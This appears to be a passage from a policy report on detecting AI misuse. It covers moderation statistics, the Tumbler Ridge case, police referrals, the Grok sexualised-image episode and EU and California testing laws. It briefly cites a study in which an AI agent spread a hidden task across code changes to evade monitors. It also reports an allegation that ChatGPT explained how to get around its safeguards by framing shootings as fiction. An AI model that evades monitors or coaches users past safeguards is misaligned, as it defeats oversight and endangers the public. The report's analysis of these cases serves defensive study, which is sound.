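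If a reviewer needs five minutes per conversation and can read for six hours a day, using the second model to screen the conversations the classifier flags cuts the number of reviewers the company needs on duty each day from about 1,400 to 26. It also cuts the number of innocent people's conversations that staff read each day from 100,000 to about 1,000.

These gains depend on the second model making different mistakes from the first. If the classifier flags a novelist's murder scene because the language is vivid, the second model may well flag it too, and then far more than 1% of the false alarms will remain.

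The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. A further review takes away some of the user's privacy, but a ban can make them lose their work, and a call to the police can do much more harm. A company can therefore use a sensitive classifier at the start, provided that it requires much better evidence before it punishes anyone.

### What a provider cannot see

The calculation assumes that the company can check every conversation, but often it cannot. A developer cannot see what people do with its open-weight models on their own computers, and strict moderation of hosted tools may push people determined to misuse AI towards such models.

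Some business customers have contracts under which the provider deletes prompts and answers soon after the model responds. A hospital or a law firm has good reasons to want this. The provider can still filter each exchange as it happens, but nobody can go back to look for a pattern or investigate a complaint.

Even with full records, moderators struggle when a user splits a harmful project into innocent-looking parts. Pramod and colleagues found that their monitors often flagged such projects at the wrong moment. They cite earlier work in which harmless requests placed between the harmful steps made the project harder to recognise. They also cite a study in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over many code changes. In that study, showing the monitors more of the history did not solve the problem, but a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious steps did catch the agent.

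Spreading the parts over several accounts, or over several companies' tools, makes the project harder still to recognise.

Sometimes the harm is complete before anyone could review it. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, the completed harm typically came ten messages after an agent's first harmful commitment for split-up projects, but only two messages after it for prompt injections. Nobody can recall stolen data once the agent has sent it. Similarly, a single sexual deepfake is enough to cause harm, and the user can save it at once.

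### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Moderators can also find a dangerous user without preventing the harm. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's minister for AI that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

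The user opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it missed her, and the company found the account only after her name became public.

On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). That spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account.

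OpenAI acknowledges the flag, the ban, the decision not to call the police and the second account. Reports of the debate inside the company are less certain. Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that some employees saw warnings of real violence and urged leaders to notify the police. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to Canadian ministers, McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes (2026) add that the system had flagged her conversations several times that month.

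British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco on September 21, 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. It also alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe despite inadequate protections, and that one telephone call could have prevented the attack. No court had tested these allegations when the province sued (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The claim about the telephone call will be especially hard to prove, because almost eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and nobody knows what the police would have found in June 2025 or what they could lawfully have done about it.

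Survivors, witnesses and victims' families have also sued. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims in total in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the latest lawsuits because it left mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

ChatGPT's replies to the shooter are also in dispute. The magazine Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that the replies praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and later included advice on improving it. It also reported that they had explained how to get around ChatGPT's safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction. On December 3, a judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations secret and ordered their release on December 8, except for those about weapons and explosives.

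OpenAI first asked the court to send dozens of the claims to British Columbia, arguing that they concern local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. On December 7 it asked for dismissal, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police and does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, reports that OpenAI also accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. OpenAI said ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

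If those counts are right, the model's refusal training often worked. But 1,800 refusals to one person is also the kind of pattern that account-level review is meant to catch. Whether review missed it depends largely on how many of the refusals came after the ban, on the account that OpenAI did not know was hers.

### How OpenAI's rules changed

In 2025, OpenAI told users in *Helping people when they need it most* that reviewers "may refer" a case to the police if there was an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By the time of O'Leary's letter, sixteen days after the attack, the company had loosened its criteria so that reviewers could find a risk of imminent violence even if the user had not discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June 2025.

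O'Leary said the work on the criteria took place "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and did not get an answer. If they took effect before the attack, OpenAI had a standard under which it would have reported this user, but apparently did not apply it to accounts it had already closed. A company that loosens its criteria should recheck its recent decisions. Canada's AI minister later asked OpenAI to do this for a year of flagged messages, and Altman replied that the work had begun, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

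In April 2026, OpenAI replaced "may refer" with a statement that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The June 2025 case did not meet that standard, which still applies. The real change is in how reviewers interpret it, which outsiders cannot see.

O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive the automated flags are. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, objected that OpenAI had not provided a plan for meeting its commitments on police referrals, and argued for legal obligations instead of voluntary ones.

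On October 30, OpenAI announced measures short of calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause an account after this happens several times. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence.

### When should a provider tell the police?

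The argument for early warning is that a missed attack is much worse than a needless report. Let *p* be the probability that a user will attack someone, *B* the good that a justified report does and *C* the harm that a needless one does. Reporting does more good than harm if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*). If a justified report does 1,000 times as much good as a needless one does harm, then by this reasoning the company should report anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of attacking, long before a mass shooting looks likely.

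But *B* is large only if the police can do something useful with the report, and *C* can be large too. At a threshold of 0.1%, the company could report up to 999 harmless people for every attacker. The police might stop taking its reports seriously, which would reduce *B*, and some of the harmless people might suffer badly.

A case in Florida shows how a good report to law enforcement can help. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI alerted the FBI. In May 2026 federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages, and officers went to check on the woman. She had saved screenshots of his harassment and threats. He pleaded guilty in August to charges that included aggravated stalking and written death threats, and received eight years' probation, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a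 Chinese article based on USA Today's reporting. 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026) reports that the man told ChatGPT he had bought guns, but his lawyer said he owned none. Nobody can know whether he would have killed her, but the police could confirm the stalking without relying on the chatbot.

Police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. They accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The Florida police also received only one side of a conversation. Investigators need both sides to tell a plan from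 a story or a fantasy that the chatbot encouraged.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. That is few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, which suggests that OpenAI can apply its looser criteria without overwhelming the police. But Rijo points out that OpenAI did not report how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Without outcomes, outsiders can't tell whether most of the referrals resembled the Florida case. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including those figures.

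Moderation intrudes on privacy even when the company reports no one, because it has to scan everybody's conversations to find the few it might report. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed the practice in 2025. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a colleague. OpenAI partly accepted this argument in 2025, when it did not report people who were at risk only of harming themselves, citing the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations. The Tumbler Ridge ruling also shows that a court may later make public whatever a provider stores. OpenAI failed to convince the judge in that case that the US law protecting stored electronic communications applies to ChatGPT.

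A company may also be tempted to report users more readily when it is the target of their threats. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), Anthropic made at least nine police reports in 2026 about threats against its staff and offices. Five concerned threats that users had typed to Claude, and Anthropic gave the police those users' identifying details even when its security staff doubted the threats. Any employer would take threats against its staff seriously, but few can search private conversations for them. A provider should not report threats against itself on weaker evidence than it would require for threats against a stranger.

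Reporting may also stop people from seeking help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might confide in a chatbot first, and the chatbot could steer them towards a doctor or a friend. If they expect to be reported to the police, they may tell no one, or move to an open-weight model that cannot alert anybody. The size of this effect is unknown. It would be largest among people who would never act on their violent thoughts, and these people probably far outnumber attackers.

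On balance, a provider should report a user when trained reviewers find a serious intention to hurt other people, without waiting for a complete plan. The report should include both sides of the conversation and any doubts the reviewers have. For weaker signs, ending the chat, pausing the account or alerting a parent does less damage if the suspicion is wrong. OpenAI's current policy, as written, is close to this, but the public can't yet judge how it works in practice.

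### Wrongful bans and blocked research

Wrongful bans are much more common than wrongful police reports because there are many more bans than reports. Anthropic alone overturned about 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or about 230 a day. If the bans that nobody appealed had been wrong as often as those that were appealed, the total number of wrongful bans for the half-year would have been about 1.2 million. The true number is almost certainly lower than that, since an innocent person has more reason to appeal, but it is probably higher than 42,000.

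An appeal takes time, and the user may be unable to work while waiting. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* warns that the company may act against people who misuse the process, for example by submitting plainly unfounded complaints. That is a reasonable defence against spam, but it may discourage some innocent users from appealing.

Other mistakes harm users less than a ban does but still intrude on their privacy. OpenAI uses people's behaviour to estimate whether they are under 18. An adult whom it wrongly treats as a teenager can get the normal service back by confirming their age through Persona, an outside company, but to do so they have to share more personal information.

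Moderation hinders researchers because they ask about the same things as attackers. Refusal rates have fallen considerably since Anthropic's early classifiers, but the remaining refusals mostly affect a few professions, which an average over all users doesn't show. A filter that affects one conversation in 2,000 overall might interrupt a virologist every working day.

Programmes for vetted users, such as OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, help. But students and independent researchers will probably find it harder to prove their credentials than people who work for large employers.

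OpenAI's October rules on past mass attacks apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so they make no exception for research. ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct an attack, including which weapons the attacker used and how they got them, even if the details are available elsewhere online. OpenAI's reason is fair, since anyone can claim to be a researcher. However, the rules take a useful tool away from criminologists who study how attackers obtain guns, and a would-be attacker can still search the web for the same details.

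### The people who read the material

Moderation can harm the staff who do it. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, review earlier research that found trauma symptoms, burnout and post-traumatic stress disorder among people who moderate harmful content. Some moderators' beliefs also changed. Journalists have described shifts of up to nine hours in crowded rooms.

In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. The workers described inadequate tools, poor support from their employers and little chance of promotion, and felt that other people misunderstood the job. Only nine of the 67 did any red-teaming, so the findings apply more to moderators than to testers. They probably also understate how bad conditions can be, because the researchers recruited partly through employers and more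 than three quarters of the respondents were full-time employees, who tend to have more security than outsourced workers.

Red-teamers face a strain that moderators mostly do not, because they have to imagine what an abuser would want and then get the model to produce it, rather than judge what someone else has written. Zhang and colleagues compare them to military interrogators, actors and ethical hackers, who may have to take on roles that conflict with their own values. Little research has examined whether this work does red-teamers lasting harm.

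In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) warn that AI companies may repeat the mistakes of social media, where the public learned late what moderators endured. Their essay draws on earlier research rather than a new study. They observe that a company's own red-teamers have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse an assignment, and that confidentiality agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public. When a company sends the work to contractors abroad, the workers become harder to identify and protect. Companies also invite people from marginalised groups to test for abuse against those groups. This finds problems others would miss, but it asks the testers to relive their own mistreatment for a company's benefit.

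Automation reduces the number of people exposed to disturbing material, but it can make the job worse for the reviewers who remain. In the invented example, if 1,400 reviewers checked the classifier's alarms directly, each would see a real case of serious misuse less than once a day. Adding the second model saves the company a great deal of money, but it leaves nearly all of these cases to 26 reviewers, who would each see about 33 a day.

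Employers can limit workers' exposure to disturbing content by blurring images, showing them in greyscale, muting the sound or rotating staff through other work. Researchers have also tried having people play Tetris straight after viewing such content. Most of these methods were designed for pictures and video and do little for someone who spends the day reading or writing detailed conversations about violence.

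## How do testing and moderation make up for each other's gaps?

Before release, a company can find out what its tool can do, but not how people will choose to use it. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) organises the study of misuse around that difference. For a given system and one possible misuse of it, the framework divides the inquiry into Plausibility, Performance and Observed use.

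A misuse is plausible if the system can do the harmful thing even once. Red-teaming is the usual way to find out. One success shows that the misuse is plausible, but a failure doesn't rule it out, because tests can miss abilities. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest that testers leave a safety margin and treat a misuse as plausible if the model comes close enough that further training could make it succeed.

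Performance is how well the system does a task, including its reliability, its cost and its advantage over tools an attacker already has. Researchers measure this with fixed sets of questions, cost models and experiments such as the uplift studies in biology. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only slightly less often, so someone could plausibly use such a model to fake public opinion. The experiment could not show whether anyone would, because testing that directly would have required giving the tool to a propaganda agency and observing how the agency used it.

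Observing use shows what people do with the system, who they are and how often they do it. Experts often guess these things wrong. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police. Testing the code could not have revealed this threat, because it depended on what people wanted to do with encryption.

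Only evidence from real use can answer this last question, and most of it comes from providers' own monitoring. Journalists and outside investigators also find some cases, and for open-weight models they may be the only source. But monitoring can't prove that a misuse isn't happening, since undetected cases may differ from detected ones. Goldstein and Sastry (Sastry worked at OpenAI) pointed out that in 2024 no outside body verified that AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse.

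### When two safeguards fail together

Companies often describe their safeguards as layers, each meant to catch what the previous one missed. A second layer adds less protection the more it fails on the same attacks as the first.

Suppose a model's refusal training misses 5% of attacks and a filter around the model also misses 5%. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, one attack in 400. If the same attacks defeat both, the share is still 5%, and the filter adds no protection.

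Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a weak correlation between the layers' failures can let many more attacks through. If each layer misses a share *m* of attacks and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, the share that gets past both is *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*). With *m* at 5%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises that share from 0.25% to about 0.73%, nearly three times as much. The failures of the two checks on ChatGPT Images 2.0 seem to have been weakly correlated.

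Layers can fail together for ordinary reasons. A company may train both on the same examples, or an attacker may search for an input that beats both. If the threat model leaves out a harm, the red team won't test for it and probably nobody will build a classifier for it. A second check is therefore likely to add more if it uses different evidence, such as the generated image or the account's history, than if it rereads the same prompt.

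Unlike a single filter, monitoring gets many chances to catch a persistent attacker. If a monitor catches 20% of single attempts and detections are independent, it catches about 89% of users who try ten times, because the chance of escaping ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. It still misses 80% of those who need only one attempt. And if the monitor consistently misses a particular method, someone who uses that method ten times may be no more likely to get caught than someone who uses it once.

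A weak monitor is much more effective when the model is hard to break. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, that each failed attempt gets the user banned with probability *d*, and that the user keeps trying until they succeed or are banned. The user's chance of succeeding before being banned is then *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*).

When *d* is 20%, a user has an 83% chance of succeeding if the safeguards fail on half of attempts, 36% if they fail on 10%, and about 5% if they fail on 1%. Without the monitor, a patient user would eventually get through in all three cases. Red-teaming helps the company lower *s*, and moderation supplies *d*. But a user who can go through ten accounts, opening a new one after each ban, raises the 5% chance to about 39%, so the company also has to recognise banned users who return.

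### Turning findings into filters and incidents into tests

When a red team finds a jailbreak, the company can retrain the model and tell its moderators what the attack looks like. The moderators can then watch for it while the fix is incomplete and search old records for anyone who has already used it.

In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose doing this systematically. They list 14 kinds of threat to applications built on language models and the ways an attacker might carry out each one, and want developers to work out which records would reveal each attack. For misuse by an application's own users, their list includes repeated attempts to get around refusals. A company that keeps only the final answer of each conversation would lose much of the evidence of these attempts.

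Misuse found after release should also inform testing. As Goldstein and Sastry observe, it can prompt a new round of red-teaming against something nobody had thought of before release. For example, Scale AI's advice to test models as coding agents drew on the attack with Anthropic's coding tool that came to light in November 2025. Developers should then test each new version against the old attacks, as OpenAI does with jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

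Testers can reproduce an incident only if moderators pass on the details. A record that a user was banned for "fraud" is not enough, because testers need the prompts in order, the model version and a list of the safeguards that were running, with the user's personal details removed.

Basing tests on the cases that moderators find can also make a company too confident. If testers use only those cases, the company will get better at stopping the misuse it already catches. It still needs some open-ended testing, and reports from people outside the company, to find other kinds of misuse.

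### Releasing a tool in stages

In a staged release, a company gives a tool to a few users first and widens access as it learns how they use it. OpenAI has done this with GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for biology and drug discovery. Access began with qualified research organisations in the United States, according to i-SCOOP's *GPT Rosalind from OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* later described the models as available to eligible organisations worldwide.

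OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that a subscription doesn't automatically give access to GPT-Rosalind, and that even in an approved organisation only approved users can have it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, published in June 2026, adds that the organisations must be doing beneficial work and have strong security and governance.

Checking users in this way gives the company a reason to believe that the person asking has a legitimate purpose, which neither a red team nor a classifier can get from a prompt. The company can then let the model refuse fewer of that person's requests, as OpenAI does for vetted cyber defenders. It also knows whom to contact if something looks wrong.

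However, months of clean records from vetted scientists are little evidence of what the public would try. A company that opens such a tool to everyone should therefore treat that as a new release and test it again. Vetted users may also pass their access on to others. Releasing in stages helps only if the company leaves enough time between stages to study the records and is willing to stop.

### Outsiders who test released tools

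A bug bounty pays people who find and report flaws. Goldstein and Sastry suggested that AI companies adopt the idea from computer security, and Anthropic's paid programmes for its classifiers in 2025 and 2026 are examples. A bounty that stays open after release lets testing continue on the version people use. It also gives someone who finds a jailbreak a reason to report it instead of posting it online. But it covers only the harms the company has listed.

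Researchers who work without an invitation need protection as well. Goldstein and Sastry cite a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues for a safe harbor that would protect good-faith research from legal action and account closures.

People who study a tool's live use have met similar obstacles. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that the social network X blocked research into such images by AlgorithmWatch, a digital-rights group. Elon Musk, who controls X, sued the campaign group CCDH in 2023 over data it had collected about hate speech on the network. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026, when CCDH published one of the two main estimates of how many sexualised images Musk's chatbot had made.

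### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which also owned X at the time. In August 2025, xAI gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour*. In December, xAI made image generation and editing available to all users, according to a later lawsuit by the state of Virginia. Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph of a real person, and Grok would post the result publicly.

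In late December, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and the requests surged. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

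xAI could almost certainly have foreseen this. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* recounts that apps for undressing women in photographs had existed since about 2019. In August 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other groups asked for an investigation of the spicy mode. The federation's Winters (2026) later said the outcome resulted from "foreseeable and purposeful choices". The scale was harder to predict. One of the largest deepfake forums hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023, and Grok produced more images than that within days because it was easy to use and built into a large social network.

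Much less is clear about testing. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), an Associated Press report on the Virginia suit, mentions no pre-release test, only safeguards that the state alleges xAI declined to adopt. Virginia also cites Grok's published system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage.

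Many of the requests that worked were simple, so a tester with one photograph could have found the problem in minutes. Unless the safeguards changed after testing, xAI either didn't try such requests or tried them and released the feature anyway.

In X's first public response, a spokesperson told reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, but the feature kept running. On January 8, eight days after Musk's post, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. X restricted the feature again on January 14, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Grok's account would no longer put real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that it mostly ignored requests for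 bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The separate Grok app and website still let people make sexual content in private.

Removal was also slow. Almost 30% of the sexualised images of children that CCDH found were still on X a week or more after someone flagged them, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). X removed many others, but they remained available at a second web address.

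The delay here seems to have come from one decision that weakened every layer. If a company wants its model to allow sexual images and to assume good intent, it won't train the model to refuse them or set its filters to block them. The failures were therefore close to perfectly correlated, in the terms of the earlier calculation. Missing information can't explain the delay, because one company, unusually, had both the prompts and the posts.

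### How many images there were

Three groups separately measured the sexualized images generated by Grok. Conger et al. and CCDH each estimated a total, while AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported only proportions.

| Who measured | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from January 1–7, sorted by two AI models and partly checked by hand | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
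| CCDH | A random 20,000 from December 29 to January 8 | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | About 65%, or just over 3 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53%, of whom 81% appeared to be women |

The totals differ mostly because they are based on different definitions. CCDH included men and children, and its definition doesn't depend on consent, so it would cover Musk's picture of himself. Some of the three million images were probably jokes that people made about themselves. Even the lower estimate works out to about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

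The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled that up to about 23,000 on X. Each image in the sample represented roughly 230 on the platform, so the 95% range is about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age. In a sample of similar size, AI Forensics checked by hand the images that seemed to show minors and identified 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, which is too strong because 23,000 is the middle of a range and a sexualised image does not always meet the legal definition of CSAM. The true number is very likely in the thousands.

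### Regulators, lawsuits and the company's reply

Regulators reacted within days. Ofcom contacted X on January 5, gave it until January 9 to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on January 12 (RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*). Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok. California's attorney general began an investigation, and 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI (State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes*). They accepted that xAI's new limits seemed to have reduced the volume of deepfakes but wanted assurance that the limits would last.

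Findings have taken much longer. In February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, then announced that its staff would test X and Grok on X from accounts they controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. By October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content and was still gathering evidence. It had also found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X in certain circumstances, which X fixed at once. That flaw was not directly related to the Grok reports, but it shows that an outside tester with legal powers can get a problem fixed quickly. The European Commission's investigation was still unfinished in early December, according to Vergnolle.

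Baltimore sued in March under the city's consumer-protection law, seeking penalties and a court order (City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026)). On November 23, Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar suits under their own consumer laws. The defendants include SpaceX, X and xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product, then misled the public about how well they protected people. It argues that the January 8 limit "simply made that generation profitable" and that the companies were slow to act when users openly traded jailbreaks. Virginia seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation, the return of profits and an order against further violations.

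Oregon's attorney general similarly accuses SpaceX of having "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards" (Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026)). The states allege that Grok can still produce such images. No court has tested these claims, and Rankin observes that both suits draw heavily on news reports. The suits may not reveal much about what happened inside xAI until the companies have to hand over documents.

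SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that it had tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It said it acts against the accounts of people who try to break its safeguards and notifies the police. The people who typed the requests share the blame, and the restrictions reduced the number of images. But it is hard to call the response prompt after eight days and more than four million images, and users often only had to ask for what they wanted.

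### Can monitoring replace slow testing?

Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should treat failures of language-model applications as normal operating conditions, since no improvement to the model will remove them all. They think the main gap is monitoring that detects attacks after release and helps people respond, of the kind security teams already use for ordinary software. A company in a hurry could take this argument further and decide to release early, watch closely and fix what goes wrong.

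There is some case for releasing a model sooner and relying more on moderation. Red-teaming is slow and misses some kinds of misuse, and legitimate users have to wait for the model. A few days of real use can reveal misuse that testers would not have predicted in months.

But the approach fails when the harm can't be undone. A woman who found a sexualised picture of herself on January 5 replied to Grok, "Immediately delete this." X could delete the post, but it couldn't delete the copies other people had saved or make viewers forget the picture. An attacker who wants to use a biological weapon may need only one success, and the monitor in the earlier example would miss 80% of such attackers.

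Monitoring also depends on testing. Classifiers need examples of what to detect, and before release these come largely from red teams. Reflection AI, for instance, trained its probe partly on transcripts from automated attacks. A company that skips testing therefore starts with a worse monitor just after release, when it relies on monitoring most.

The length of testing should therefore depend on how much irreversible harm could happen between the first misuse and the fix. That harm is roughly the number of harmful outputs a day, multiplied by the days the company needs to notice and act, and by the lasting damage each output does. Releasing to a small audience first reduces the daily number, and a feature that staff can switch off at once reduces the delay. xAI had neither a small audience nor a quick response, and the harm from a single day's delay far outweighed the effort of an hour's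 testing. A developer that releases a model's weights can't use either method because it can never take the model back, so it has to rely on what it learned before release.

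## What do laws and standards require companies to test, monitor and record?

Most laws on AI misuse let companies decide how much testing to do. The laws for the most powerful models mainly require developers to write a plan for managing certain risks, follow it and report serious incidents. The laws on illegal images mostly cover removal, and only some apply to the tool that made the image. Voluntary standards cover more kinds of misuse, but no regulator can fine a company for ignoring them.

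### The EU's rules for the largest models

The EU AI Act imposes special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The provider must also reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

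Article 55 makes red-teaming compulsory, but it doesn't specify who should attack the model or for how long. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the detail. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign it must still comply with Article 55 and demonstrate this in some other way.

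The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the model. The first three are largely risks of misuse. Before release, the company decides how much of each risk it will accept, with a safety margin, and evaluates whether the model stays within that limit. If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it before going ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists filtering, continuous monitoring, refusal training and staged access among the safeguards.

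Signatories must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that already complies or the company can't find anyone qualified. Under the Code, 20 business days or more is adequate time for most evaluations. After release, the deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

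CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond existing industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopted it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Each signatory sets its own limit on acceptable risk, so two companies could both follow the Code and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. The four listed risks do not include fraud or sexual deepfakes, though a company must consider whether its model creates other systemic risks.

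Article 55 has applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act on July 27 without postponing these duties. The delays to 2027 and 2028 apply to "high-risk" systems, a separate category that includes software for sorting job applications, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

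### California and New York

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall only on "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside testers and responds to incidents. With each new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement, which it can include in a system card. If it removes sensitive information from a published document, it must keep the full version for five years.

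SB 53 requires the developer to describe its approach and makes it a violation to depart from that description, but it doesn't require any particular test. A company that promises weeks of outside red-teaming therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises very little. Publication partly offsets this incentive to promise little, because customers and journalists can compare companies' promises. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

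The definition of catastrophic risk excludes most misuse. It covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction counts. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so an attack that a criminal directs step by step seems to fall outside the definition. Fraud and sexual deepfakes would almost never reach the threshold.

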